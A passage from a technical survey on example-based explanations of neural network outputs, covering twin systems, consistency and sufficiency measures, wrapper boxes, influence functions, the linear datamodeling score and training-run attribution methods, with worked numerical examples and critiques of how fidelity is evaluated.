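Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared several such mappings. Their own method replaces each feature by its contribution to the network's output. In a linear model the contribution of a feature is its value multiplied by its weight. Suppose the weights are 3 and 0.1, and compare a query with two stored cases:

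| | Features | Contributions | Distance by features | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | | |
| Case A | (1, 10) | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| Case B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 |

Ordinary k-NN would show case B, but the search on contributions shows case A, which differs from the query mainly in a feature the model almost ignores. A deep network has no single set of weights, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with methods that trace an output back through the layers.

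On seven tabular datasets, k-NN on the best version of these contributions agreed with the network on 99.0% of test inputs on average, compared with 91.1% for ordinary k-NN. In five tests on images, the figures were 99.6% and 84.9%. Kenny and Keane first removed the training cases that the network misclassified, to compare the mappings cleanly. Agreement was lower when they left these cases in, though the ranking of the mappings hardly changed.

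High agreement is less informative than it sounds, for two reasons. First, two classifiers that are each right on 99% of inputs must agree on at least 98%, even if they work in completely different ways. Second, ordinary k-NN on the network's hidden representations already agreed with the network on 99.6% of handwritten digits, so a better mapping could raise agreement by at most 0.4 percentage points.

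The network's answer can also leak into the search. When the network has one output per class, Kenny and Keane compute each case's contributions to the class the network predicts for it, so the query's contributions depend on the prediction that the twin is supposed to match. In the tabular experiment, the best mapping reached an agreement of 1.000 on all three datasets with more than two classes. On the four datasets with two classes, where the network has only one output and no class has to be chosen, it reached between 0.967 and 0.991. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in the larger output layer help separate the classes, but the leak could produce the same pattern.

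Even a program that returned an arbitrary training case with the predicted label would agree perfectly with the model. Kenny and Keane designed the score to compare mappings, and they describe twin systems as closer to justifying an output than to making the network's reasoning transparent.

Even without a leak, two models can give the same outputs using different features. One classifier might recognise cats by their ears and another by the sofa behind them. If every cat in the test set is on a sofa and every dog is on a lawn, the two classifiers agree on every photograph, but a query's nearest neighbours under one would be poor evidence of how the other classified it.

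Zhang and colleagues found something similar in real networks. To estimate which training examples mattered to a target network without access to its parameters, they trained substitute networks on the same data, and trained some of them to imitate the target's outputs as well. Imitation brought the outputs closer but hardly improved the attribution scores. For a small convolutional network standing in for a larger one of a different design, the rank correlation with the results of retraining fell from 0.137 to 0.118. Similarity of design mattered much more. A deeper version of the target's own design reached 0.277, while a network of about the same size but a different design reached 0.099.

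A surrogate can also match a network closely yet lack the accuracy that made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs scored 0.92 on the paper's measure of closeness to the network, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

Agreement also tends to fall as the number of examples shrinks. Iwata and Yoshikawa use a surrogate that adds up the query's similarities to training examples, each multiplied by a fitted weight. When they fitted it to an already trained network and allowed only a few examples, agreement was low. They then trained the network and the surrogate together, with one penalty for disagreement and another for the number of examples in use. This raised agreement and kept the network's accuracy about the same. The joint method requires training a new network, so it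 can't explain one that is already in use.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Agreement requires a surrogate that makes predictions, but many systems only display examples. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that need only the model f, which gives each input x a label f(x), and the explainer e, which gives it an explanation e(x). Both measures take another input x′ at random from the inputs that arise in practice:

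consistency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

Consistency is therefore the chance that another input with the same explanation gets the same label. Sufficiency covers more inputs, because an explanation can apply to an input without being the one the system shows for it. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labels one landscape "savannah", other landscapes with zebras should get that label too, even if the system's explanation for them is "contains a baobab tree". Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole system.

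For nearest neighbours, the explanation is the stored example closest to the query. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest two rules for when it applies to another input. Under the first, the explanation applies to any input with the same nearest neighbour, which makes sufficiency the same as consistency. Under the second, it applies to every input within a fixed distance, and the two measures can differ.

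Suppose eight queries all lie within that distance of a stored photograph P, and three of them lie even closer to another photograph, Q.

| Number of queries | Network's label | Photograph shown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cat | P |
| 1 | Fox | P |
| 1 | Cat | Q |
| 2 | Fox | Q |

If the eight queries are the whole population, consistency and sufficiency can be calculated for each query that P explains. The system shows P for five queries, and the network labels four of them "cat", so consistency for each of those four is 4/5, or 0.8. P applies to all eight queries, and the network labels five of them "cat", so sufficiency for the same four is 5/8, or about 0.63. For the "fox" query explained by P, consistency is 0.2 and sufficiency is about 0.38. A user who saw P beside that query would have been misled about the network's label for similar photographs.

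The formulas use neither the true labels nor the model's internals, so the measures are easy to apply but also easy to satisfy. Dasgupta and colleagues show that average consistency equals the accuracy of someone who guesses the network's label from the explanation alone, choosing each label as often as it occurs with that explanation. A system that explains every "cat" prediction with the same photograph of a cat, and every "dog" prediction with the same photograph of a dog, therefore has perfect consistency for any cat-or-dog classifier. Its sufficiency under the distance rule would probably be much lower, because a high score would require the classifier to label most inputs close to the cat photograph "cat".

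The measures are hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of inputs and, for each one, find the other inputs with the same explanation and compute the share that also have the same label. An input whose explanation occurs only once counts as zero. They tested this on decision trees that served as both model and explainer, so the true value was 1. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. When k-NN served as both, the number of samples needed grew with k and with the size of the training set.

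If every input gets its own explanation, no finite sample is large enough to estimate consistency reliably. The proof compares two explainers. One gives every input a different explanation, so its consistency is 1. The other sorts an infinite set of inputs into pairs with opposite labels and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite sample will almost surely never contain both members of a pair, so the two explainers look identical.

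This is a serious limitation for displays of several examples. There are about 166 million ways to choose three photographs from 1,000, so most displays will be unique unless the retriever keeps returning the same few. One remedy is to treat similar explanations as equal. For example, one method gives each input feature a numerical share of the prediction. On census data, cutting these numbers to one decimal place raised the method's estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95. A developer could group training photographs into clusters and count two displays as equal if their photographs come from the same clusters. The result would then depend heavily on the grouping, and grouping by label would bring back the problem of the two-photograph system.

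The scores also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, and found that a different one of four explanation methods was the most consistent in each. A hospital therefore can't assume that consistency measured on its own patients will be the same at another hospital.

### Letting the examples make the prediction

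A more radical solution is to determine the output from the examples, so that nobody has to check whether the two match. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a network as usual, then fit a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box, to the network's last hidden representations of the training texts. The wrapper box then makes the predictions in place of the network's own output layer.

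They tried three such classifiers. One is k-NN with five neighbours. Another is a decision tree, which sorts texts into groups, called leaves, by a series of thresholds and predicts the majority label of the leaf. The third, L-means, divides the training texts into as many clusters as there are classes and gives a new text the majority label of the nearest cluster. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent for three language models and two tasks, and the change in percentage points when a wrapper box makes the predictions instead.

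| | BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting toxic speech** | 80.85 | 82.77 | 81.38 |
| k-NN | +0.74 | +0.96 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | +0.32 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| L-means | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| **Judging whether one sentence follows from another** | 90.28 | 91.75 | 90.85 |
| k-NN | +0.11 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Decision tree | −0.92 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| L-means | −2.82 | −0.84 | −0.12 |

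Accuracy changes by less than one point in 17 of the 18 comparisons. But only a quarter of the texts in the first task are toxic, so accuracy can stay almost the same even when the system catches fewer of them, which would matter to a moderator concerned mostly with missed toxic speech. With DeBERTa, the network caught about 74% of the toxic texts, k-NN 68% and the decision tree 62%.

Su and colleagues measure faithfulness by completeness, which means showing every training example that the classifier used for the prediction. For k-NN, five texts are enough, but the decision tree and L-means need far more. The decision tree for toxic speech has at most eight leaves for 6,980 training texts, so a leaf holds more than 870 on average. The two L-means clusters for the same task hold 1,800 and 5,180 texts, and the three for the sentence task hold roughly 170,000 to 190,000 each. L-means computes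 its answer from only two or three cluster centres, but these are lists of numbers that users could not interpret.

A developer can shorten the display, but this makes it less complete. Su and colleagues suggest choosing a subset whose majority label matches the prediction, since otherwise the display might appear to contradict the answer. Suppose three of the five neighbours are toxic and the two closest are benign. A display with only one example would have to skip those two and show the third-closest. It would look coherent but hide that the vote was three to two.

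The explanation is also complete only for the last step of the computation. The five neighbours determine the vote, but they are the nearest five because of representations the network learned from all 6,980 texts. The display doesn't show why the network places these texts close together.

Su and colleagues state that the examples explain the wrapper box and not the original network. The two have similar accuracy, but that doesn't show that they give the same answers. On toxic speech, DeBERTa is wrong on 17.2% of texts and its k-NN wrapper on 16.3%. If the errors fell on entirely different texts, the two would disagree on about a third of the test set. Su and colleagues also built wrapper boxes on four larger language models, such as Llama 3, without fine-tuning them. These wrappers were much more accurate than the models themselves, so they must have given different answers on many texts.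 On those texts, the wrapper's neighbours support a label that the language model did not choose.

A wrapper box is therefore a good option for someone who is free to replace the classifier, but it does not help explain a decision that a network has already made.

### Whether a network consults stored cases

Wrapper boxes suggest a general objection to every method that finds examples after the network has answered. Laid out in steps, it runs:

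1. A faithful explanation reflects the process that produced the output.
2. A stored case belongs to that process only if the model consulted it while computing the output.
3. A trained network computes its output from the query and its parameters, and consults no stored cases.
4. Cases that a separate program finds afterwards therefore do not belong to the process, and showing them is not a faithful explanation.

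The first step is close to a definition. The third is true of ordinary networks, since deleting the training data after training would not change any output. (Networks that compare the query with stored prototypes and language models that look up documents before answering are exceptions.) The argument therefore depends on the second step. Su and colleagues come close to stating it when they write that a wrapper box's examples "must have been consulted during inference". They classify influence functions as unfaithful because these functions only estimate an effect afterwards.

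But the second step excludes too much, including two of the three wrapper boxes. As Su and colleagues note, a decision tree needs only its thresholds and the majority label of each leaf to make a prediction, so a developer could throw the training texts away. The same is true of L-means once the cluster centres are labelled. Su and colleagues still count the texts in the leaf or cluster as a faithful explanation, because those texts determined the label. If determining a stored quantity is enough for a tree, it is hard to see why it should never be enough for a network.

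The first reply to the argument is that training examples shaped the parameters, and the parameters produced the output. We can write out this link exactly in a simple case, where only the last layer of a network is trained, starting from weights of zero. Every training step adds some multiple of an example's representation to the weights, so the final weights are a weighted sum of representations. The network's output on a query is then a weighted sum of the query's similarities to the training examples, which is the form Iwata and Yoshikawa use for their surrogate.

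For example, suppose two training examples have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 2 and −1 in the sum. The layer's weights are then (2, −1). For a query with the representation (3, 1), the output is 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5, to which the first example contributes 6 and the second −1.

This reply shows that training examples can be causes of an output even though the network never looks them up. It doesn't show that three particular photographs were the important ones, because the sum runs over the whole training set and there may be many ways to write it. With a third example at (1, 1), the same layer weights also equal 3 times the first example minus the third. The output is still 5, but the three examples now contribute 9, 0 and −4. Nobody could tell from the finished layer alone which sum describes its training.

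The second reply concerns how the network processes the query now. If the query and a stored photograph have the same representation at some layer, every later layer computes the same thing for both, so the network in effect no longer distinguishes them. A photograph can therefore show what kind of input the network is treating the query as, whether or not anyone stored that photograph.

This supports a claim about shared processing but doesn't settle what caused the output. A photograph outside the training set could have the same representation and illustrate the processing just as well, even though it had no effect on the parameters. The reply also depends on how closely the representations match, and small distances are good evidence of shared processing only in the directions that the later layers use. Suppose the output layer gives a weight of 10 to the first number in the representation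 and 0 to the second, and answers "cat" when the total is above 9. A query at (1, 0) gets a total of 10 and the label "cat". A stored photograph at (0.8, 0) is only 0.2 away but gets a total of 8 and a different label, while one at (1, 5) is 5 away and gets the same total as the query.

The two replies therefore justify different captions for the same training photograph. A developer can write that the network treats the photograph and the query alike if their last-layer representations closely match in the directions that affect the output. To write that the network outputs "cat" because it trained on this photograph, the developer needs evidence of what the network would have output if it had not trained on the photograph.

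## Testing fidelity by changing the training data

The direct way to get that evidence is leave-one-out retraining. A developer deletes the photograph, trains the network again on everything else, and compares the two networks on the query. If θ stands for the original parameters and θ₋z for those of the network trained without example z, then

effect of z = L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ),

where L(q; θ) is the loss on the query. A positive effect means that training on z made the network more confident in the label it gave. If the effect is large enough, the network without z gives a different label. This is fidelity in a causal sense: an example explains an output if the output would differ without it.

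This would take 50,000 training runs for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so researchers mostly estimate the effects and use retraining to check the estimates.

### How the influence function approximates retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the influence function in steps that amount to the following:

1. Give z an adjustable weight. Training minimises the average loss J(θ) over n examples. Subtract ε times the loss on z, so that ε = 0 keeps the full dataset and ε = 1/n removes z.
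2. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ) − ε g(z) = 0.
3. Raise ε slightly from zero. The minimum has to move so that the equation still holds, which gives H · dθ/dε = g(z), or dθ/dε = H⁻¹g(z).
4. Assume that the minimum keeps moving at this rate until ε reaches 1/n. The parameters without z are then about θ + (1/n) H⁻¹g(z).
5. Multiply this shift by the query's gradient to get the rise in loss given earlier, (1/n) ⟨g(q), H⁻¹g(z)⟩.

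Suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², and the data are 1, 2 and 6. Training gives the mean, 3. The average loss has curvature 1 and the gradient for the point 6 is −3, so the predicted shift from removing that point is −3/3 = −1, giving θ = 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The error comes from step 4, because the curvature of the summed loss changes when the point is removed. It matters less with more data, and with 1,000 points the predicted shift is 99.9% of the true one.

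Step 2 requires training to have reached a minimum. Step 3 requires the Hessian H to have an inverse and the loss to have only one minimum, and a strongly convex loss guarantees both. Neural networks have many minima, developers usually stop training before reaching one, and the Hessian then often has directions of zero or negative curvature. Its size is also a problem, since it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

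Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe the usual fixes in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Developers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal (damping) so that it can be inverted. They then approximate the product of the inverse and the gradient without writing out the matrix.

### Why the estimates disagreed with retraining

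Koh and Liang showed that the estimates worked on a network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each network, they took a query with a high loss, picked the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, retrained the network without each image in turn, and computed the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects. They did this with and without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss closer to convex.

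| Network | Digits | Digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Basu and colleagues concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. The digit columns fit this conclusion, but the CIFAR-10 columns are less regular, and for VGG13 and ResNet18 the estimates were better without weight decay. Each figure comes from one query and 40 images, so a correlation of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero. The table therefore supports a general decline in accuracy with depth better than it supports any particular comparison.

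The measured effects were also doubtful. Basu and colleagues continued training the finished network without the image, for 6% of the original number of steps, instead of retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two queries were below 0.15. But when they trained the network for two more passes on all the data, the loss on one of the two queries fell by 0.679. A change of that size with nothing removed could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) later argued that this retraining procedure is not valid for most applications of deep learning, which attributes part of the apparent failure to the test.

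Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement into five parts.

| Part | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Starts from new random parameters | Starts from the finished network |
| Proximity gap | Lets the parameters move any distance | Damping keeps them near their old values |
| Non-convergence gap | Includes the effect of training for longer | Includes only the lower weight on z |
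| Linearisation error | Follows the true response | Follows a straight line |
| Solver error | Involves no matrix inverse | Approximates the inverse |

Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps for most of the networks tested. The estimates therefore differed from retraining mainly because they approximate a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens if the trained network stops fitting z while its other predictions and its parameters stay close to what they were. The influence function matched this quantity well on a wide range of tasks, including image classification and language modelling.

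Influence functions had been judged inaccurate, but this result meant that they were accurate about a different quantity. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson that researchers should state what an approximation is meant to estimate before they judge it. That quantity helps someone looking for mislabelled data, because fitting a wrong label distorts the network. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why the network predicts "cat". If the finished network can forget one photograph while keeping its other predictions, the user learns how much it relies on fitting that photograph, but a network trained without the photograph from the start might have learned the same thing from others.

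In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) then weakened the theoretical objection. They studied unrolled differentiation, which follows an actual training run and calculates how a change in one example's weight would have altered every later step. They proved that if training runs long enough, with shrinking steps, and settles in a local minimum, the result converges to the influence function, apart from shifts along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof does not require the loss to be convex. In a small regression task, the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and they agreed more closely when the steps were smaller. The proof still assumes that training converges, so it is less useful for networks that developers stop training early.

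### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example from a large dataset changes little, so a common test now removes many at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models trained on random subsets. A developer draws subsets S₁ to S_M of equal size, often half of the training set, and retrains on each. With R(q, z) as the attribution score,

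G(S) = the sum of R(q, z) over all z in S,

F(S) = the average output on q of models retrained on S,

LDS = rank correlation between G(S₁), …, G(S_M) and F(S₁), …, F(S_M).

The output may be the log-odds of the correct label, and developers average the result over many queries.

For example, suppose four training photographs, A to D, have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −1 for a query that shows a cat. The developer retrains the model on four pairs.

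| Subset | Predicted, G | Actual, F | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |
| B, D | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |

The rank differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · (4² − 1)) = 0.8. The LDS compares only rank order, so it doesn't matter that the predictions and outputs are on different scales. The error comes from A and B, which together affect the output less than their scores predict. They might be near copies of each other, which a sum of separate scores can't account for.

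With only a few subsets, the score is biased as well as noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows in a test on CIFAR-10 that a score corrected for this bias is as accurate with 32 subsets as an uncorrected score is with 96.

They also show how much the score depends on training noise. Networks trained on identical data differ because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. A random seed fixes both, so developers retrain on each subset with several seeds and average the outputs. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. With R seeds per subset, the noise multiplies the correlation (in its ordinary, unranked form) by 1/√(1 + λ/R). Vary and colleagues report median values of λ for three setups, and these give the highest score that a perfect method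 could expect:

| Setup | λ | Ceiling, 1 seed | Ceiling, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An LDS of 0.45 would be close to perfect on CIFAR-10 with one seed but mediocre on WikiText-2 with five seeds. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the influence function, scored 0.464 on WikiText-2 with five seeds, where the ceiling is about 0.96. Most of that shortfall comes from the method rather than from noise.

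Ordinary error bars do not show this problem. *dattri* (2024), which describes a software library for data attribution, reports mostly small error bars for LDS across five seeds of the attributed model and across five draws of subsets. But seed noise in the retrained models lowers the expected score by the same factor in every draw, so the error bars can be small even when the score is too low.

### What randomness does to a claim about one output

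On CIFAR-10, switching the seed changes the output more than switching to a different random half of the data. If the effects of individual images add up, the variance between random halves is a quarter of the sum of 50,000 squared effects. With λ at 3.43, the typical effect of one image is then roughly 1/200 of the standard deviation between seeds. A developer would need about 340,000 training runs with the image and as many without it to measure an effect that small at twice its standard error. An image with ten times the typical effect would need about 3,400 of each.

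This is why Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They argue that when training is noisy, even a method that predicts the distribution of retrained models well can correlate poorly with leave-one-out retraining. They propose predicting how removing an example changes that distribution, since the spread of outputs may change even when the average hardly does. In a small regression task, they found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction most, and another whose removal shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply. Detecting this second kind of dependence would not raise a method's LDS if the LDS were computed on averages.

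*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) likewise finds that the measured effects themselves vary with the initial parameters and batch composition, and advises users to consider this variance before trusting an estimate.

An average effect across many networks doesn't establish why the user's particular network gave its answer. Suppose 90 of 100 networks trained with a certain photograph answer "cat", and 85 of 100 trained without it do. The photograph raises the chance of "cat" by five percentage points. If we pair the networks by seed, between 5 and 15 of the 90 that answer "cat" would have answered differently without the photograph. The upper limit is 15 because only 15 of the networks trained without it give another answer. The user's network is one of the 90, but it is probably not one of those 5 to 15. The caption "the network answered 'cat'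 because of this photograph" would therefore be wrong most of the time, even though the photograph has an effect on average.

The instability can also affect which attribution method looks best. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from its own scored attempts, and looks for the attempts that taught it a certain behaviour. With each attempt's fluency controlled for, the length of the gradient identified these attempts in one training run, its direction did in another, and both did in a third. Two of the three runs, taken alone, would have led to the wrong general conclusion. In this kind of training, removing an attempt can also change all the model's later attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* argues that this change is part of the removed attempt's effect, which a calculation that holds the later data fixed therefore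 measures incompletely.

### Following a single training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead holds the noise constant by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the output depends only on which examples the training includes. The claim is then about how one particular network would have turned out if trained on different data.

Their method computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, through all of training. It works backward from the query through the training steps. At each step it calculates how much changing the weight of each example in that batch would have altered the final output, then it adds up each example's contributions over all steps. If βᵢ is the total for example i, the predicted output after dropping a set of examples is the original output minus the sum of their βᵢ. As *Data Attribution via Sketched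 Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one such calculation per query is enough to predict the output for every possible subset.

When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random sets of 1% of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The existing methods they compared reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Those methods scored lower partly because they aim to predict the average over seeds. Even so, the 0.96 correlation shows that the effect of training data on one network can be predicted almost perfectly, which the earlier literature gave little reason to expect.

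The method has three practical limits. First, its accuracy falls as more data is removed, and is clearly lower at 20%, because the prediction is a straight line and the true response is curved. Second, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, so explaining 1,000 predictions takes as much as several thousand training runs. Third, training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Standard training often isn't smooth, so the developer may have to modify it. One simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

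Cheaper methods that follow the training run make more approximations. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined where their errors come from. They measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step and keeping everything else the same. The estimate for an example in step t* is

η g(q)ᵀ [(I − ηH) for every later step, multiplied together] g(z),

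where η is the learning rate, or step size, and may differ between steps. The example first changes the parameters by η g(z), and the product then carries that change through the rest of training.

This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each network.

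| Network | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

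Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. A higher learning rate makes the straight-line approximation less accurate at each step, and the errors accumulate until the end of training, so examples from late in training are easier to attribute than early ones. For the convolutional network, the same formula is nearly useless at one learning rate and good at another. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to the method and training setup it was measured with, and a developer who changes the learning rate has to measure it again. Deng and colleagues also estimate the error for each example without retraining, and their estimates correlate with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89. A system could use these estimates to withhold the examples whose scores are least reliable.

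### Cheaper tests and what they reward

In many papers, researchers retrain the model less often or not at all. The simplest option is to remove only the top-ranked examples and retrain. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes this test in a catalogue of evaluation methods, along with a reversed version in which the developer keeps the influential examples, gives all the others random labels, and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

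In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training passages for a generated sentence and retrained a small language model from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by their method, DABGO, raised the loss on the sentence more than removing those chosen by BM25 and two other methods. They tested four sentences, which is few given how much retrained models can vary.

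Their main measure was the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model for one more step on the chosen examples. The score is |p − p′| / p, where p and p′ are the probabilities of the generated text before and after that step. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Method | Wikipedia, 1 passage | Wikipedia, 20 passages | Literature, 1 passage | Literature, 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
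| Random | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

BM25 scores best for a single Wikipedia passage without using the model, much as word overlap did best on the selection relevance score. The tail-patch test measures how much the model would still learn from a passage. If the model has already learned a passage thoroughly, another training step on it changes little, however important it was during training. A passage that was never in the training data can score highly if it resembles the output. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a passage that makes the output less likely can also raise a method's score.

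The test also suits DABGO, which ranks passages by how much a few steps on the output change their loss. To a first approximation, a step on passage z changes the loss on q by as much as a step on q changes the loss on z, since both changes are proportional to ⟨g(q), g(z)⟩. Apart from a rescaling of the gradients, DABGO's ranking and the test measure the same thing, so the retraining experiment is better evidence for the method, even though it is small.

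In *IAEval*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measure sufficiency. For each query, they train a new model on only the 100 top-ranked examples and check whether it makes the same prediction as the model trained on all the data. Sufficiency is the percentage of queries for which the two predictions match. They compared three scores for ranking examples: the cosine of the representations, the cosine of the gradients, and representer points, which split the output into one contribution per training example. Two of the datasets are in English and the others are in Chinese.

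| Top 100 chosen by | Sentiment | Entailment | Chinese sentiment | Chinese question matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Gradients | 99.8 | 98.2 | 100 | 98 |
| Representer points | 99 | 98.4 | 93 | 65 |
| Random | 28 | 32.6 | 55.8 | 47.4 |

A model trained on 100 examples that all have the label "positive" will answer "positive" to anything. If the top 100 mostly share the predicted label, as they very probably do for the gradient cosine, sufficiency will be near 100% even if the examples are otherwise unrelated to the query. The random baseline does not guard against this, because random examples have mixed labels. This baseline also scores lower than it normally would, because Gu and colleagues first discarded the queries that models trained on 100 random examples usually got right. A better baseline would draw 100 random examples with the predicted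 label.

Gu and colleagues' completeness test has the same weakness. (Su and colleagues use "completeness" to mean showing every example a classifier used.) They train small models on ten examples from each of several points along the ranking, then find the cut that gives the largest difference between average sufficiency above and below it. In a two-class task, a ranking that put every example with the predicted label first, in any order, would produce a nearly perfect curve. On English sentiment, the representation cosine scored 91.7 and the gradient cosine 87.7, but neither score is evidence that the method found anything beyond the class.

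### From random subsets to the five examples on the screen

LDS avoids the problem with labels, but it scores a method on a sum over thousands of examples, while a user sees perhaps five. A method can do well on the sum and badly on those five, or the reverse. Suppose that 49,995 training images each shift the output by one unit, some up and some down, and that five images shift it by 20 units each. The five account for 2,000 of the 51,995 units of squared effect, or about 4% of the variance between random halves. A method that scored all the ordinary images correctly and gave the five a score of zero would have a correlation of 0.98. A method that found exactly those five and gave every other image zero would show the user the right images but have a correlation of about 0.2.

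A useless display can therefore score high and a good one low. Real effects will not follow this pattern exactly, but random subsets are still a poor test of the top of the ranking whenever many small effects outweigh a few large ones.

Near copies create another difficulty because they make an example's measured effect depend on how much other data is missing. Suppose two copies of a photograph together raise the log-odds of "cat" by 2.0, and either one alone raises them by 1.9. Removing one copy lowers the output by only 0.1, so leave-one-out retraining makes each copy look unimportant, even though removing both lowers it by 2.0. In random halves of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so the average effect of a copy is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 1.9 = 1.0. When the subsets leave out only 1% of the data, it is about 0.12. The figures 0.1, 1.0 and 0.12 are all correct, so a paper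 that reports an LDS needs to state the subset size for users to interpret the score.

MAGIC's near-perfect results also come from random deletions. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 contains 500 images, most of them irrelevant to the query, and rarely includes both copies of a duplicated image. The five top-ranked images are much more likely to overlap, and when they do, adding up their separate effects gives the wrong total.

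The more direct test is to delete all five displayed examples together, retrain with several seeds, and compare the result with deleting five random examples of the same class. This also takes much less compute than testing the examples one at a time. With the CIFAR-10 noise figures above, five images that each have 20 times the typical effect would together shift the output by about half the standard deviation between seeds, if their effects add up. About 35 training runs with the five images and 35 without them would be enough to detect this shift.

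## Whether influential examples are also relevant ones

A system that shows users the training examples with the highest influence scores usually presents them as relevant too. This works only if users can recognise how the examples that shaped an output bear on it. Much of the evidence comes from language models' answers to factual questions, where the standard of relevance is obvious. For example, a training document is relevant to the answer "Warsaw" if it states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

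### Fact tracing

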